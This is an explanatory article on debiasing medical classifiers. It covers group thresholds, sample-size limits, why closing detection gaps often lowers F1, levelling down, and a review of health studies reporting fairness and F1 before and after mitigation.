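A threshold of 0.38 gives an equal opportunity ratio of exactly 1 for the patients used to choose it, but new patients will have different scores. When a developer sets a threshold just below the twelfth-highest score among 16 cases, the share of future cases above it averages 71% and falls between 48% and 89% in 95% of samples, however the scores are distributed.

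If the true detection rate in group A is 75%, the ratio for new patients could therefore range from 0.63 to 1.19. It would be below 0.8 in about one sample in six, and the adjusted classifier would again fail the four-fifths rule. Hardt and colleagues assume that the developer knows the true rates, so they don't address this problem.

In *FaiREE*, Li, Zou and Zhang (2022) applied an existing threshold method to simulated datasets of 1,000 people, setting it to keep the gap in true positive rates between groups below 8 percentage points. On test data the gap averaged 12 points, and in the worst 5% of runs it was more than 26. In a second simulated population, the gap averaged 25 points.

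FaiREE proposes a method of the same name that considers only pairs of thresholds highly likely to keep the gap within the limit, and picks the pair with the fewest expected errors. With the same 8-point limit, the average gap was 3 points in both populations. Because of this caution, the method was less accurate than the existing one in the first population (62.1% versus 66.3%). With a 12-point limit, the two methods were about equally accurate in that population.

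The guarantee requires a minimum number of true cases in each group:

minimum cases = log(δ ÷ 2) ÷ log(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. To keep the gap below 10 points with 95% probability, each group needs at least 36 cases. Group B has 16, so the method can only guarantee a gap below about 21 points. The classifier's original gap was 19 points, so the developer could leave the classifier unchanged and still be within that limit.

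Even 36 cases is too few in practice. The formula gives the smallest number at which at least one pair of thresholds qualifies, and the pairs that qualify at that number are extreme, such as those that flag almost nobody in either group. Demographic parity is easier to guarantee because the minimum of 36 applies to all patients in the group, not just to cases, and group B has 80 patients. Equalized odds is harder because it requires at least 42 cases and 42 people without the condition in each group.

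Methods that act before or during training have the same problem, since they also estimate rates or gaps from the available cases. The problem is easier to quantify with thresholds.

### Similar ratios, different patients

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight debiasing methods on 32 tasks, running each one 20 times. The tasks came from five datasets, one about healthcare needs and the others about income, credit, reoffending and bank deposits. The table shows average results for four of the methods. Each ratio is the disadvantaged group's average rate divided by the advantaged group's.

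| Method | Demographic parity ratio | Equal opportunity ratio | True positive rate, disadvantaged group | True positive rate, advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.86 | 60.5% | 70.4% |
| Reweighing | 0.86 | 1.02 | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| Artificial examples (FairSMOTE) | 0.86 | 1.03 | 68.7% | 66.9% |
| Adversary | 0.77 | 0.99 | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Equalized odds adjustment after training | 0.84 | 0.96 | 63.1% | 66.0% |

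All four methods improved both ratios, partly by raising rates in the disadvantaged group and partly by lowering them in the other group. Reweighing and FairSMOTE, which both remove the link between group and label, brought selection rates closest together and slightly reversed the gap in detection. These averages are encouraging, but even the smallest dataset had 1,000 people, many more than the depression studies had.

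Methods that achieve similar ratios can change decisions for quite different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, tuned several methods to similar accuracy and fairness on five non-medical datasets. In every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it change under all of them.

Running the same method again can also change whose decisions it alters. On census income data, constrained training changed the decisions for 19% of people in an average run, but only 0.06% had their decision changed in all ten runs. With separate thresholds, the figures were 8.6% in an average run and 8.5% in all ten. Reject option classification has no random element, so it changed the same people's decisions every time.

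The methods also differed in how many people they selected. On the same data, reject option classification reached parity mostly by selecting fewer men, and about 9% of people received the favourable decision. A method that transforms the inputs before training reached a similar level of parity while selecting about 17%. If the favourable decision were a referral for further tests, a clinic using the second method would refer almost twice as many patients.

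## Why does closing a gap usually lower F1?

Most debiasing methods close a gap in detection partly by flagging more patients in the group with the lower rate. This raises F1 only if the share of newly flagged patients who are ill is more than half the current F1, and it is often smaller than that.

### The half-F1 rule

By the definition of F1, half of it is a plain fraction:

F1 ÷ 2 = true positives ÷ (cases + patients flagged)

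Suppose a classifier flags *k* more patients, of whom *j* have the condition. The number of cases stays the same, so the top of the fraction grows by *j* and the bottom by *k*. This raises the fraction only if *j* ÷ *k* is larger than the fraction was to begin with, in the same way that a student's average rises only if the next mark is above it. So F1 rises if:

*j* ÷ *k* > F1 ÷ 2

The rule also works in reverse. Removing flags raises F1 only if the share of true cases among them is below half of F1.

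F1 for the 200 patients is 0.703, so flagging more patients raises it only if more than 35.2% of them are ill. Among the 64 people in group B whom the classifier doesn't flag, only 7 are ill, or 11%. Those with scores just below the threshold are probably ill more often than that, but less often than the people above it, of whom 56% are ill. As the developer lowers the threshold further, the share of newly flagged patients who are ill falls.

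In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that for any classifier whose scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

The threshold that maximises F1 depends on every patient's score, so a patient with a 10% risk might be flagged in one batch and not in another. If a classifier can't tell ill patients from healthy ones at all, flagging everybody maximises its F1.

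### The running example after debiasing

The table compares several ways of closing the gap between groups A and B. Group B's thresholds of 0.38 and 0.33 come from the earlier example of separate thresholds. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.35, the classifier finds 12 of group B's 16 cases and raises 16 false alarms.

| Change | Cases found (of 64) | False alarms (of 136) | Equal opportunity ratio | Demographic parity ratio | F1 |
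|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 19 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.703 |
| Threshold of 0.38 in group B | 48 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.701 |
| Threshold of 0.35 in group B | 48 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.686 |
| Threshold of 0.33 in group B | 49 | 31 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.681 |
| Higher threshold in group A | 36 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.637 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.38 adds nine flags in group B, and three of those patients are ill. That is 33%, just short of the 35.2% needed to keep F1 from falling, so F1 hardly changes. A developer who wants both ratios to pass the four-fifths rule could lower the threshold further to 0.35, but the three extra flags are all false alarms and F1 drops to 0.686. Full demographic parity requires four more flags, only one of them for a patient who is ill, and F1 drops to 0.681.

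The last row shows levelling down. The developer leaves group B's threshold unchanged and raises group A's until the classifier finds only 27 of group A's 48 cases, with 6 false alarms. Detection is then 56% in both groups. The change removes 15 flags, of which 9 (60%) were correct, which is why F1 falls so much further.

The equal opportunity ratio is 1 whether the developer lowers group B's threshold to 0.35 or lowers group A's true positive rate to match group B's. With the first option, the classifier finds three more ill people than before, and with the second it misses nine more. F1 ranks the two options correctly here, at 0.686 and 0.637, but neither metric shows that the first option leads to 12 more diagnoses than the second.

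### Why developers end up levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that levelling down happens because of how developers choose between models. Many pairs of thresholds can equalise detection between groups, and developers usually pick the model with the highest accuracy or F1 among those that are equal enough.

Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. The best-scoring solution is therefore often to add uncertain flags in the worse-served group and remove uncertain flags in the better-served one. Bringing the worse-served group all the way up would mean flagging people who are more clearly healthy, which would reduce accuracy more.

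Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in White patients. The developer can first flag more Black patients, up to the point where false alarms would become too frequent. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by missing more cancers in White patients, which does nothing for Black patients. They also ran sample code for Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 on income and credit data. In both cases, the methods reached parity by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

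Closing a gap sometimes lowers performance for every group. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), adjusting thresholds to satisfy equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and in the worst-off intersectional group. The paper attributes this to equalized odds, which limits every group to the performance the classifier can achieve for the group it serves least well.

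Publishing each group's detection rate before and after debiasing would be enough to expose such losses.

### The loss that no method can avoid

Suppose the scores are accurate in both groups and the developer has already chosen the threshold with the highest F1. That threshold is the same for both groups under the half-F1 rule, because a patient's group makes no difference to whether flagging them raises F1. If detection rates are already equal at this threshold, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity without any loss of F1. Otherwise, the developer has to move at least one group's threshold away from the best value to equalize the rates, and F1 can't rise.

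The first few extra flags lower F1 only slightly, because patients near the threshold that maximizes F1 are ill at a rate close to half of F1. In the running example, the first nine extra flags in group B lower F1 by 0.002, and the next seven lower it by 0.020.

A more sophisticated debiasing method can't avoid this. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker where neither can be improved without giving up some of the other. They proved that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the decision rules on the frontier apply a separate threshold for each group to each person's probability of the outcome. The frontier depends on the population, the value of each outcome and the fairness measure, but not on whether the developer changes the data, the training or the decisions.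 In one of their examples, a method that changed the training produced group-specific thresholds even though it had no access to the protected attribute.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, developed a way to estimate the frontier from data. They use accuracy instead of F1, so with no fairness requirement the best threshold is a risk of 50%. For equal opportunity, the best thresholds become:

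- better-detected group: 1 ÷ (2 − λ ÷ *s*)
- worse-detected group: 1 ÷ (2 + λ ÷ *s*)

Here *s* is the number of cases in the group divided by the number of patients in both groups, and λ is how strongly the developer enforces equality. In the running example, *s* is 0.24 for group A and 0.08 for group B. If λ is 0.05, the thresholds are 56% for group A and 38% for group B. The threshold for group B, the smaller group, moves twice as far, but group A's also moves, so the most accurate way to equalise detection includes some levelling down.

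The method requires only each patient's group and a "soft label" (the probability that the patient has the condition), not their symptoms or test results. It estimates the thresholds on one part of the data and the resulting error rate and gap on the rest.

Soft labels are hard to get in medicine because a record usually contains a single yes-or-no diagnosis rather than a probability. Sharma and colleagues averaged labels from several people for a set of photographs. For census data they used the predictions of a logistic regression, which are less reliable. A hospital could ask several doctors to assess each patient independently, or use a model it knew to be accurate in every group. If the probabilities came from biased diagnoses, the estimated frontier would be biased too.

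The method also needs a lot of patients. When a group's cases make up 8% of all patients, as group B's do in the running example, the published guarantee for the equal opportunity thresholds requires at least about 1,150 patients at 95% confidence, and many more if the estimate has to be precise. The guarantee is conservative, so a smaller sample might be enough, but 200 patients are far too few to rely on the guarantee.

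In practice, debiasing methods often lose more F1 than the theory requires. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data with a penalty for unfairness. In all three, the penalty led to models that could have served one sex better without serving the other worse. An F1 loss after debiasing can therefore come partly from the fairness requirement itself and partly from the method used to meet it.

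### When F1 doesn't have to fall

The argument that F1 must fall holds only if the classifier is already as good as it can be, its threshold already maximizes F1, and the labels are correct. These conditions often aren't met.

The threshold is the easiest to check. Many programs use 0.5 by default, which is usually too high for F1. In the running example, if the scores were accurate and evenly spread between 0.38 and 0.50, about 44% of the group B patients in that range would be ill. Flagging them would then raise F1 and close the gap in detection. In fact, 3 of the 9 were ill, but with so few patients, one more case would have been enough to raise F1.

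A classifier may also be underfitted, meaning it hasn't learned all the useful patterns in the data. If a better model found 12 of group B's cases with the original 7 false alarms, the equal opportunity ratio would be 1 and F1 would rise to 0.733. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property taxes, notes that a trade-off is inevitable only if nothing can improve accuracy for the worst-off group. It cites studies that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

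Mottez, Fay and colleagues report a similar result for chest X-rays in *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025). They kept most of a neural network unchanged but replaced its final layer with a more flexible classifier built from many decision trees. Across four conditions, the gaps by sex, age and race narrowed, and overall performance stayed the same or improved. They measured performance by AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so the effect on F1 at any one threshold is unknown.

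Even here, not everyone gained. Among women with fluid around the lungs, the miss rate fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for White patients and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black patients, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian patients. (The paper says it chose thresholds that would find more than 95% of cases, which doesn't fit miss rates of about 15%.)

Debiasing can also act as regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from relying on patterns that won't hold in new data. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, trained models to tell happy tweets from sad ones. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, so a model could do well by recognising the dialect. The test data had no such pattern. Reweighting the training data raised F1 from 72.1% to 76.2%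 and cut the gap in true positive rates from 40 points to 15. (The F1 here counts both kinds of tweet, which makes it equal to accuracy.)

The same method lowered F1 much more on their second dataset, where the task was to guess people's occupations from short biographies. The gap between men and women shrank from 16.7 points to 8.6, but the average F1 over the 28 occupations fell from 76.0% to 69.2%. Another method reduced the gap to 10.8 points and lowered F1 only to 75.1%.

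The tweets are a favourable case for debiasing because the link between dialect and mood existed only in the training data. A clinic's future patients will often show the same difference in prevalence as its past ones. A model that uses this difference predicts better, and preventing it from doing so lowers F1. Debiasing is more likely to help if the difference came from how researchers recruited their participants.

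### Gains that biased labels hide

If the labels are wrong, measured F1 can fall even though the classifier has improved. Suppose that, with the threshold at 0.35, six of group B's 16 false alarms are people who are ill but were never diagnosed, and that group B has no other undiagnosed cases. The original classifier had flagged two of the six.

| | Original classifier | Threshold of 0.35 in group B |
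|---|---|---|
| F1 by the recorded labels | 0.703 | 0.686 |
| F1 by the true condition | 0.701 | 0.740 |
| Group B's cases found, by the true condition | 11 of 22 | 18 of 22 |

The change added 12 flags. Only 3 were correct according to the records, but 7 (58%) were actually correct. That share is well above half of F1, so the change raised the true F1, but a developer who trusted the records would reject it.

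Researchers rarely have the true labels needed to check this. *ABCFair* (2024), a comparison of debiasing methods, used a dataset on school performance that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. The models learned from the biased labels. They showed the usual trade-off when tested against the biased labels, but fairer models were more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels.

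*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) questions whether the trade-off means anything when the labels record past unfairness. Accuracy then partly measures how well a model reproduces that unfairness, so it's not surprising that making the model fairer lowers its accuracy.

Biased labels don't always produce a biased model, however. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled a random quarter of one group's positive images as negative in several medical imaging datasets, then tested the trained models on correct labels. Performance didn't fall significantly where the group was hard to recognise from the image, because the models learned what the disease looked like from the other group. Where the group was easy to recognise, the models did worse, mostly for the underdiagnosed group. A model that couldn't easily recognise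 the group would correctly flag many undiagnosed patients, but a test against the faulty records would count them as false positives and lower its F1.

Even so, a developer can't assume that a fall in F1 is really an improvement. To check, the clinic would have to re-examine some of the patients who count as false alarms according to their records, and preferably some whom the classifier didn't flag.

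### What F1 misses in a clinic

Even with perfect labels, a fall in F1 doesn't necessarily mean that patients are worse off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) judged 32 performance measures by two criteria: whether a model with the correct probabilities is expected to get the best score, and whether the measure either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only one to fail both.

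One reason is that F1 ignores true negatives. If 1,000 healthy people were added to the 200 patients and the classifier labelled them all correctly, the false positive rate would fall from 14% to under 2%, but F1 would still be 0.703. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) points out that this can be appropriate in some fields. For example, nobody cares how many irrelevant documents a search engine didn't return, but in medicine it matters that a healthy person avoids a biopsy. F1 also depends on which outcome counts as positive. If the positive class were healthy people, the same classifier would have an F1 of 0.860 with the same 38 errors.

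F1 also builds in a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms that involves no clinical judgment. By the half-F1 rule, finding one more case raises F1 only if it adds fewer than (2 − F1) ÷ F1 false alarms. That limit is about 1.8 in the running example and about 10 for the sepsis model, which has an F1 of 0.18. The limit depends on how good the classifier is and not on the disease, so a worse classifier can add more false alarms per extra case and still raise its F1.

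Doctors can weigh false positives against missed cases very differently from F1. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help decide how extensive the surgery should be. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, which accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, and they considered 5% to 40% reasonable. At the 10% threshold the model's F1 was 0.82, so its highest possible F1 is at least that. If its scores were accurate, the threshold that maximised F1 would be half the highest possible F1, or at least 41%, which is above that range.

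*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently with their clinical utility* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) shows how this can favour the wrong test. It compares hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have, where doctors would do up to 10 biopsies to find one cancer. The table shows how two of the tests perform on 10,000 patients.

| | Cancers found (of 2,000) | Unnecessary biopsies | F1 |
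|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 60% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| Test with 99% sensitivity, 47% specificity | 1,980 | 4,240 | 48% |

The second test finds 780 more cancers but requires 4,220 more biopsies, or about 5.4 for each additional cancer, so doctors with that limit should prefer it. However, the first has a clearly higher F1. A variant of F1 can give more weight to finding cases, but Assel and Vickers found that a weight that ranked their tests correctly at 20% prevalence did not at 12.5%.

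In the running example, whether debiasing is worthwhile can depend on how missed cases are weighed against false alarms. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.38 finds three more cases and causes six more false alarms, so it's worthwhile if finding a case matters more than avoiding two false alarms. If treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 20%, as in the earlier net benefit calculation, finding a case is worth four false alarms. All three lower thresholds in group B then do more good than the original classifier, although they have a lower F1. Levelling down does more harm than good by either measure.

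Finally, F1 changes with prevalence even if the classifier's error rates don't. The first of the two cancer tests has an F1 of 60% when 20% of patients have the disease, but 46% when 9% do. Comparing F1 between groups is therefore misleading. In the running example, F1 is 0.750 in group A and 0.563 in group B. If the classifier had group A's true and false positive rates in both groups, group B's F1 would still be only 0.621, because fewer of its members are ill. To equalise F1, a developer would have to make the classifier more accurate in group B than in group A, or make it worse in group A.

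## How much F1 has debiasing cost in health studies?

In the health studies that report F1 before and after debiasing, the change ranges from a fall of 0.17, for one network in the EEG study of depression, to a rise of about 0.13. Small losses are the most common result. Much of the variation comes from how many patients a classifier flags after debiasing and which version of F1 the researchers calculate, and has little to do with fairness.

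### A minimum standard for the trade-off

Almost any method can narrow a gap if performance doesn't matter, so a study needs a standard for how much loss of performance is too much. Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, used Fairea, which Hort and three co-authors published in 2021.

Fairea compares a debiased classifier with deliberately spoiled copies of the original. The analyst overwrites a random share of the original's answers with one fixed answer, then a larger share, until every patient gets the same answer. At that point there is no gap between groups, but the classifier is useless. For the 200 patients in the running example, overwriting answers with a flag would on average give these results:

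| Share of answers overwritten | Gap in true positive rates | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 points | 0.703 |
| 25% | 14 points | 0.614 |
| 50% | 9 points | 0.556 |
| 75% | 5 points | 0.515 |
| 100% | 0 points | 0.485 |

These combinations form a baseline. If a debiasing method narrows the gap but lowers F1, Fairea classifies the result as a good trade-off when F1 is above the baseline for that gap and a poor one when it is below. If both improve, the result is "win-win". The two remaining categories are for methods that widen the gap, with or without a gain in performance.

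The baseline F1 of 0.485 is easy to beat. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.38 closes the gap with an F1 of 0.701, but levelling down, with an F1 of 0.637, also counts as a good trade-off. Dang and colleagues add a stricter minimum for medicine, 90% of the original performance. That is 0.633 here, so levelling down still passes. It would fail the 99% minimum they suggest for high-stakes uses.

The study tested seven methods that adjust a trained classifier's output, using three types of model on four medical and four non-medical datasets. All seven lowered average F1, and five narrowed the gaps between groups on average. The best balance between F1 and fairness came from reject option classification and from a method that moves the disadvantaged group's threshold until its true positive rate matches that of the whole population. In the running example, the second method's target for group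 B would be a true positive rate of 70%, or about 11 of the 16 cases, and group A would stay at 75%. The equal opportunity ratio would rise to 0.92, and F1 would be 0.701.

Both methods could harm fairness on attributes they were not correcting for. Reject option classification widened the equalized odds gap on another attribute in 36% of cases, and the threshold method did so in 18%. Performance generally fell further on the medical datasets than on the others. In many of the medical datasets, one outcome is much rarer than the other, which makes it harder to improve fairness without losing performance.

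In the Fairea results for medical datasets with very unequal outcomes and a small disadvantaged group, equalized odds adjustment and a variant that tries to keep risk scores calibrated stood out for beating the baseline. On average, though, that variant left the gap in true positive rates unchanged.

### When F1 follows the number of flags

In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) studied 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction with medication such as methadone in the United States. Their models predicted two outcomes, dropping out early (54% of episodes) and staying for more than 180 days (39%).

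They report accuracy and each group's error rates but not F1, which can be calculated from those rates and the group sizes. The table gives results by race for their best model, which used gradient boosting, a way of combining many small decision trees. A "flag" is a prediction that the outcome will happen.

| Outcome and method | Equal opportunity ratio | Patients flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
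| Early dropout, no debiasing | 0.71 | 48% | 0.634 |
| Early dropout, reweighing | 0.98 | 48% | 0.633 |
| Early dropout, constrained training | 0.97 | 64% | 0.690 |
| Early dropout, group thresholds | 0.99 | 51% | 0.642 |
| Staying, no debiasing | 0.56 | 21% | 0.432 |
| Staying, reweighing | 0.80 | 21% | 0.428 |
| Staying, constrained training | 0.98 | 21% | 0.425 |
| Staying, group thresholds | 0.99 | 47% | 0.563 |

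F1 fell by no more than 0.007 when a method left the number of flags about the same, and it rose when a method added flags. Group thresholds more than doubled the number of patients predicted to stay, and about 44% of the added predictions were right. By the half-F1 rule, more than 22% had to be right for F1 to rise.

That doesn't make the new predictions good. A program that flagged everyone would have an F1 of 0.70 for early dropout and 0.56 for staying, which would match or beat nearly every result in the table. The original models flagged too few patients to maximize F1, and some of the debiasing methods happened to increase the number flagged.

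The gain also depends on treating staying as the positive outcome. A clinic would mainly want to find the patients who are likely to leave, so it can offer them reminders, transport or counselling. The next table gives F1 for group thresholds with leaving as the positive outcome, along with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for staying and leaving.

| Version of F1 | No debiasing | Group thresholds |
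|---|---|---|
| Staying is positive | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Leaving is positive | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Macro F1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The same change in predictions is an F1 gain of 0.13, a loss of 0.08 or a gain of 0.02, depending on how F1 is calculated. Accuracy fell from 65.9% to 62.6%. Among patients who left within 180 days, the share the model wrongly predicted would stay rose from 14% to 37%. A clinic relying on the model might not have offered those patients help.

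F1 can stay almost the same while detection rates shift substantially between groups. Before debiasing, the model detected 79% of early dropouts among Black patients and 56% among White patients. Reweighing brought these rates to 61% and 60%, and F1 changed by only 0.001. Across all 366,825 episodes, the reweighed model would find about 6,300 fewer Black patients who were going to drop out and about 6,400 more White patients. Black patients also got fewer false alarms, as their false positive rate fell from 57% to 37%. Whether they are better off depends on how much the extra support helps and how much harm a false alarm does.

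Closing age gaps lowered F1 more. For predicting long stays, the equal opportunity ratio by age was 0.33 before mitigation, because the model detected 67% of long stays in the oldest group and only 22% in the youngest. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.86, and constrained training raised it to 0.96. F1 fell from 0.432 to about 0.41, while the number of flags fell only slightly.

Group thresholds worked poorly with the one neural network in the study. Its equal opportunity ratio by race rose from 0.67 to 0.83 for early dropout but only from 0.58 to 0.59 for staying. Wang and colleagues suspect that most of the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for new thresholds to change much.

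### A higher F1 with less equal detection

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, found a clear gain in F1 and a smaller demographic parity gap. Their models predicted which patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days. The test data covered 20,203 hospital encounters, 2,254 of them followed by a return.

The study compared an ordinary random forest with one that also used information about which data were missing from each record and weighted patients during training to bring the racial mix closer to that of a target population. Unlike the weights in reweighing, these ignore the outcome, so they don't remove a difference in prevalence between groups.

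Macro F1 rose from 0.514 to 0.546, and the 95% intervals (0.508–0.521 and 0.539–0.553) don't overlap. The largest difference in selection rates between racial groups shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points. However, the equal opportunity ratio (the lowest true positive rate divided by the highest, which the paper calls the equalized odds ratio) fell from 0.444 to 0.291. After the change, the model detected returns in the worst-served group at 29% of the rate in the best-served one.

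The intervals for that ratio are wide (0.22–0.69 before and 0.10–0.55 after), so the apparent decline may be due to chance. But even the better figure is far below 0.8.

A drop in the number of flags could explain much of this pattern. If a classifier flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, halving both rates shrinks the difference from 20 points to 10 but leaves the ratio at 0.50. Both forests were also trained as if the two outcomes were equally common, which inflates risk scores when only 11% of patients return. Fewer flags would then mean fewer false alarms, which can raise macro F1.

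The fairness gain didn't carry over to a second dataset, which contained synthetic insurance claims and had 12,801 test episodes. Macro F1 rose from 0.575 to 0.583, but the difference in selection rates widened from 69 to 73 percentage points. Because the two additions to the model were introduced together, it is unclear which one raised F1 in either dataset.

### When a correction overshoots

Osagie, Ayo-Ogbor and Balasundaram (2026), in *A Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Framework for Sexual and Reproductive Health*, applied similar bias corrections to two datasets. One has 2,126,413 records from sexual health services in England, and the models predicted whether a person received care. The other has about 1,200 people screened for polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder, and the models predicted the diagnosis.

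The corrections, applied before, during and after training, included adding artificial examples, reweighing the data, constraining training towards demographic parity, removing inputs closely correlated with ethnicity and setting separate thresholds for ethnic groups. Osagie and colleagues conclude that such methods can substantially reduce bias, but that the trade-offs vary by model.

Their figures support this for logistic regression on the PCOS data, where the demographic parity ratio improved from 1.31 to 1.05 and F1 fell only from 0.60 to 0.59. With the other two models, the correction overshot equality and reversed the disparity. The random forest's ratio went from 1.26 to 0.75 and its F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.66. For gradient boosting, F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.72, but the ratio went from 1.08 to 0.57. The gap in true positive rates went from 6 points in favor of one group to 23 points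 in favor of the other.

The paper describes several of these changes as improvements because the ratios fell, but they moved further from 1, the value that indicates equality. The significance test for the PCOS data (p = 0.035) has the same problem. It compares the three models' ratios before and after mitigation, so it shows that the ratios fell but not that they moved closer to 1.

On the English data, the corrections introduced a disparity into two models that had almost none. Before correction, the ratios were 0.94 for the random forest and 0.93 for gradient boosting, which pass the four-fifths rule. Afterward they were 0.66 and 0.77, which fail it. F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.70 for the random forest and stayed at 0.73 for gradient boosting. The data included over two million records, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

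On the same data, the ratio and difference in logistic regression's selection rates together imply that the model flagged more than 99% of people. That left hardly any room for groups to differ, which explains its seemingly ideal result, in which the ratio moved from 0.99 to 1.00 and F1 stayed at 0.53.

The F1 scores appear to be averages over the two outcomes, weighted by how common each outcome is, because recall equals accuracy in every row of the results. About 10% of the people in the PCOS data had the diagnosis, so a program that labelled everybody as not having PCOS would have a weighted F1 of about 0.85. That is higher than any of the three models scored before or after debiasing. The models' weighted precision is 0.81 throughout, roughly what flagging people at random would give. The F1 changes on this dataset are therefore weak evidence of how much debiasing would lower the F1 of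 a model that can detect PCOS.

The researchers also tuned the thresholds on test data, which usually makes results look better than they would be for new patients.

### The smaller datasets

*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It applied 12 debiasing methods to six types of model on seven health datasets, and measured fairness in 11 ways and performance in four, including F1. Together with two ways of comparing groups, these choices give 69,696 configurations.

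They found that debiasing often lowers performance but that the trade-off is "neither universal nor linear". Some methods improved fairness with very little loss. This agrees with the opioid study, where F1 fell by anywhere from almost nothing to a few hundredths, depending on the attribute and method.

Three of the seven datasets have fewer than 1,500 records: 677 women tested for diabetes, 878 patients with sepsis and 1,245 patients who had a heart attack. Testing many configurations can't make up for having so few cases. In the sepsis dataset, 4% of the patients died, or about 35 people, of whom about 14 were women. Criscuolo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation for datasets of this size, so each test fold would contain about three women who died. If a classifier failed to predict one of those deaths, the women's true positive rate in that fold could change by a third.

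The researchers removed records with missing values and extreme measurements. In a hospital, extreme measurements often belong to the sickest patients, so performance on the remaining records may not match performance on the ward. The researchers' fairness limit is also looser than the four-fifths rule. It accepts ratios from about 0.74 to 1.35, so a method could meet it and still fall below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

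In the smallest study, an earlier one, Jiang and colleagues recorded remote mental health interviews on video with 73 people, 51 with a mental health condition and 22 controls. Psychiatrists and other clinic staff confirmed each person's group. The classifiers used facial expressions, voice, choice of words and a heart rate estimated from the video, separately and in combination.

To reduce unfairness by gender, race, education and age, the researchers corrected one attribute at a time. They gave each group its own threshold and chose the most accurate thresholds that met an equalized odds constraint. They learned these thresholds within five-fold cross-validation and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

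The equalized odds ratio rose for all four attributes, whichever one the thresholds targeted, and the study also reports better demographic parity ratios. Macro F1 fell by an average of 0.06 across the attributes and types of input. Classifiers that used heart-rate patterns or a language model's representation of the transcript did not follow the general pattern. A preliminary attempt to build the constraint into training worked less well than the thresholds.

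If a classifier correctly labels 14 of the 22 controls and 41 of the 51 patients among the 73 people, its macro F1 is 0.71. Misclassifying one more control would lower that by about 0.02, so the average loss of 0.06 is equivalent to wrongly labelling about three more controls as ill.

Jiang and colleagues did not report equal opportunity ratios. The equalized odds ratio can rise because false alarms became more equal, even if detection stayed the same or became less equal. A single false alarm can also change the false positive part of the ratio sharply. A test fold of about 15 people has only four or five controls, and splitting them by gender might leave two in each group. If one group had no false alarms and the other had one, the ratio for that fold would be 0.002, since the formula adds only 0.001 to each rate.

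### The results side by side

The table lists large datasets first and those with fewer than about 1,500 patients last. An arrow separates the figures before and after debiasing. "Binary" F1 treats one outcome as positive, as in the running example.

| Study and data | Size | Attribute | Method | Fairness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large or mixed** | | | | | |
| Wang and colleagues, early dropout | 366,825 episodes | Race | Reweighing, constrained training or group thresholds | Equal opportunity ratio 0.71 → 0.97–0.99 | Binary, 0.634 → 0.633–0.690 |
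| Wang and colleagues, staying | 366,825 episodes | Race | The same three | Equal opportunity ratio 0.56 → 0.80–0.99 | Binary, 0.432 → 0.425–0.563 |
| Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, diabetes | 20,203 test encounters | Race | Weights and missing-data inputs | Parity difference 0.206 → 0.124; equal opportunity ratio 0.444 → 0.291 | Macro, 0.514 → 0.546 |
| Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, claims | 12,801 test episodes | Race | The same | Parity difference 0.693 → 0.730; equal opportunity ratio 0.656 → 0.625 | Macro, 0.575 → 0.583 |
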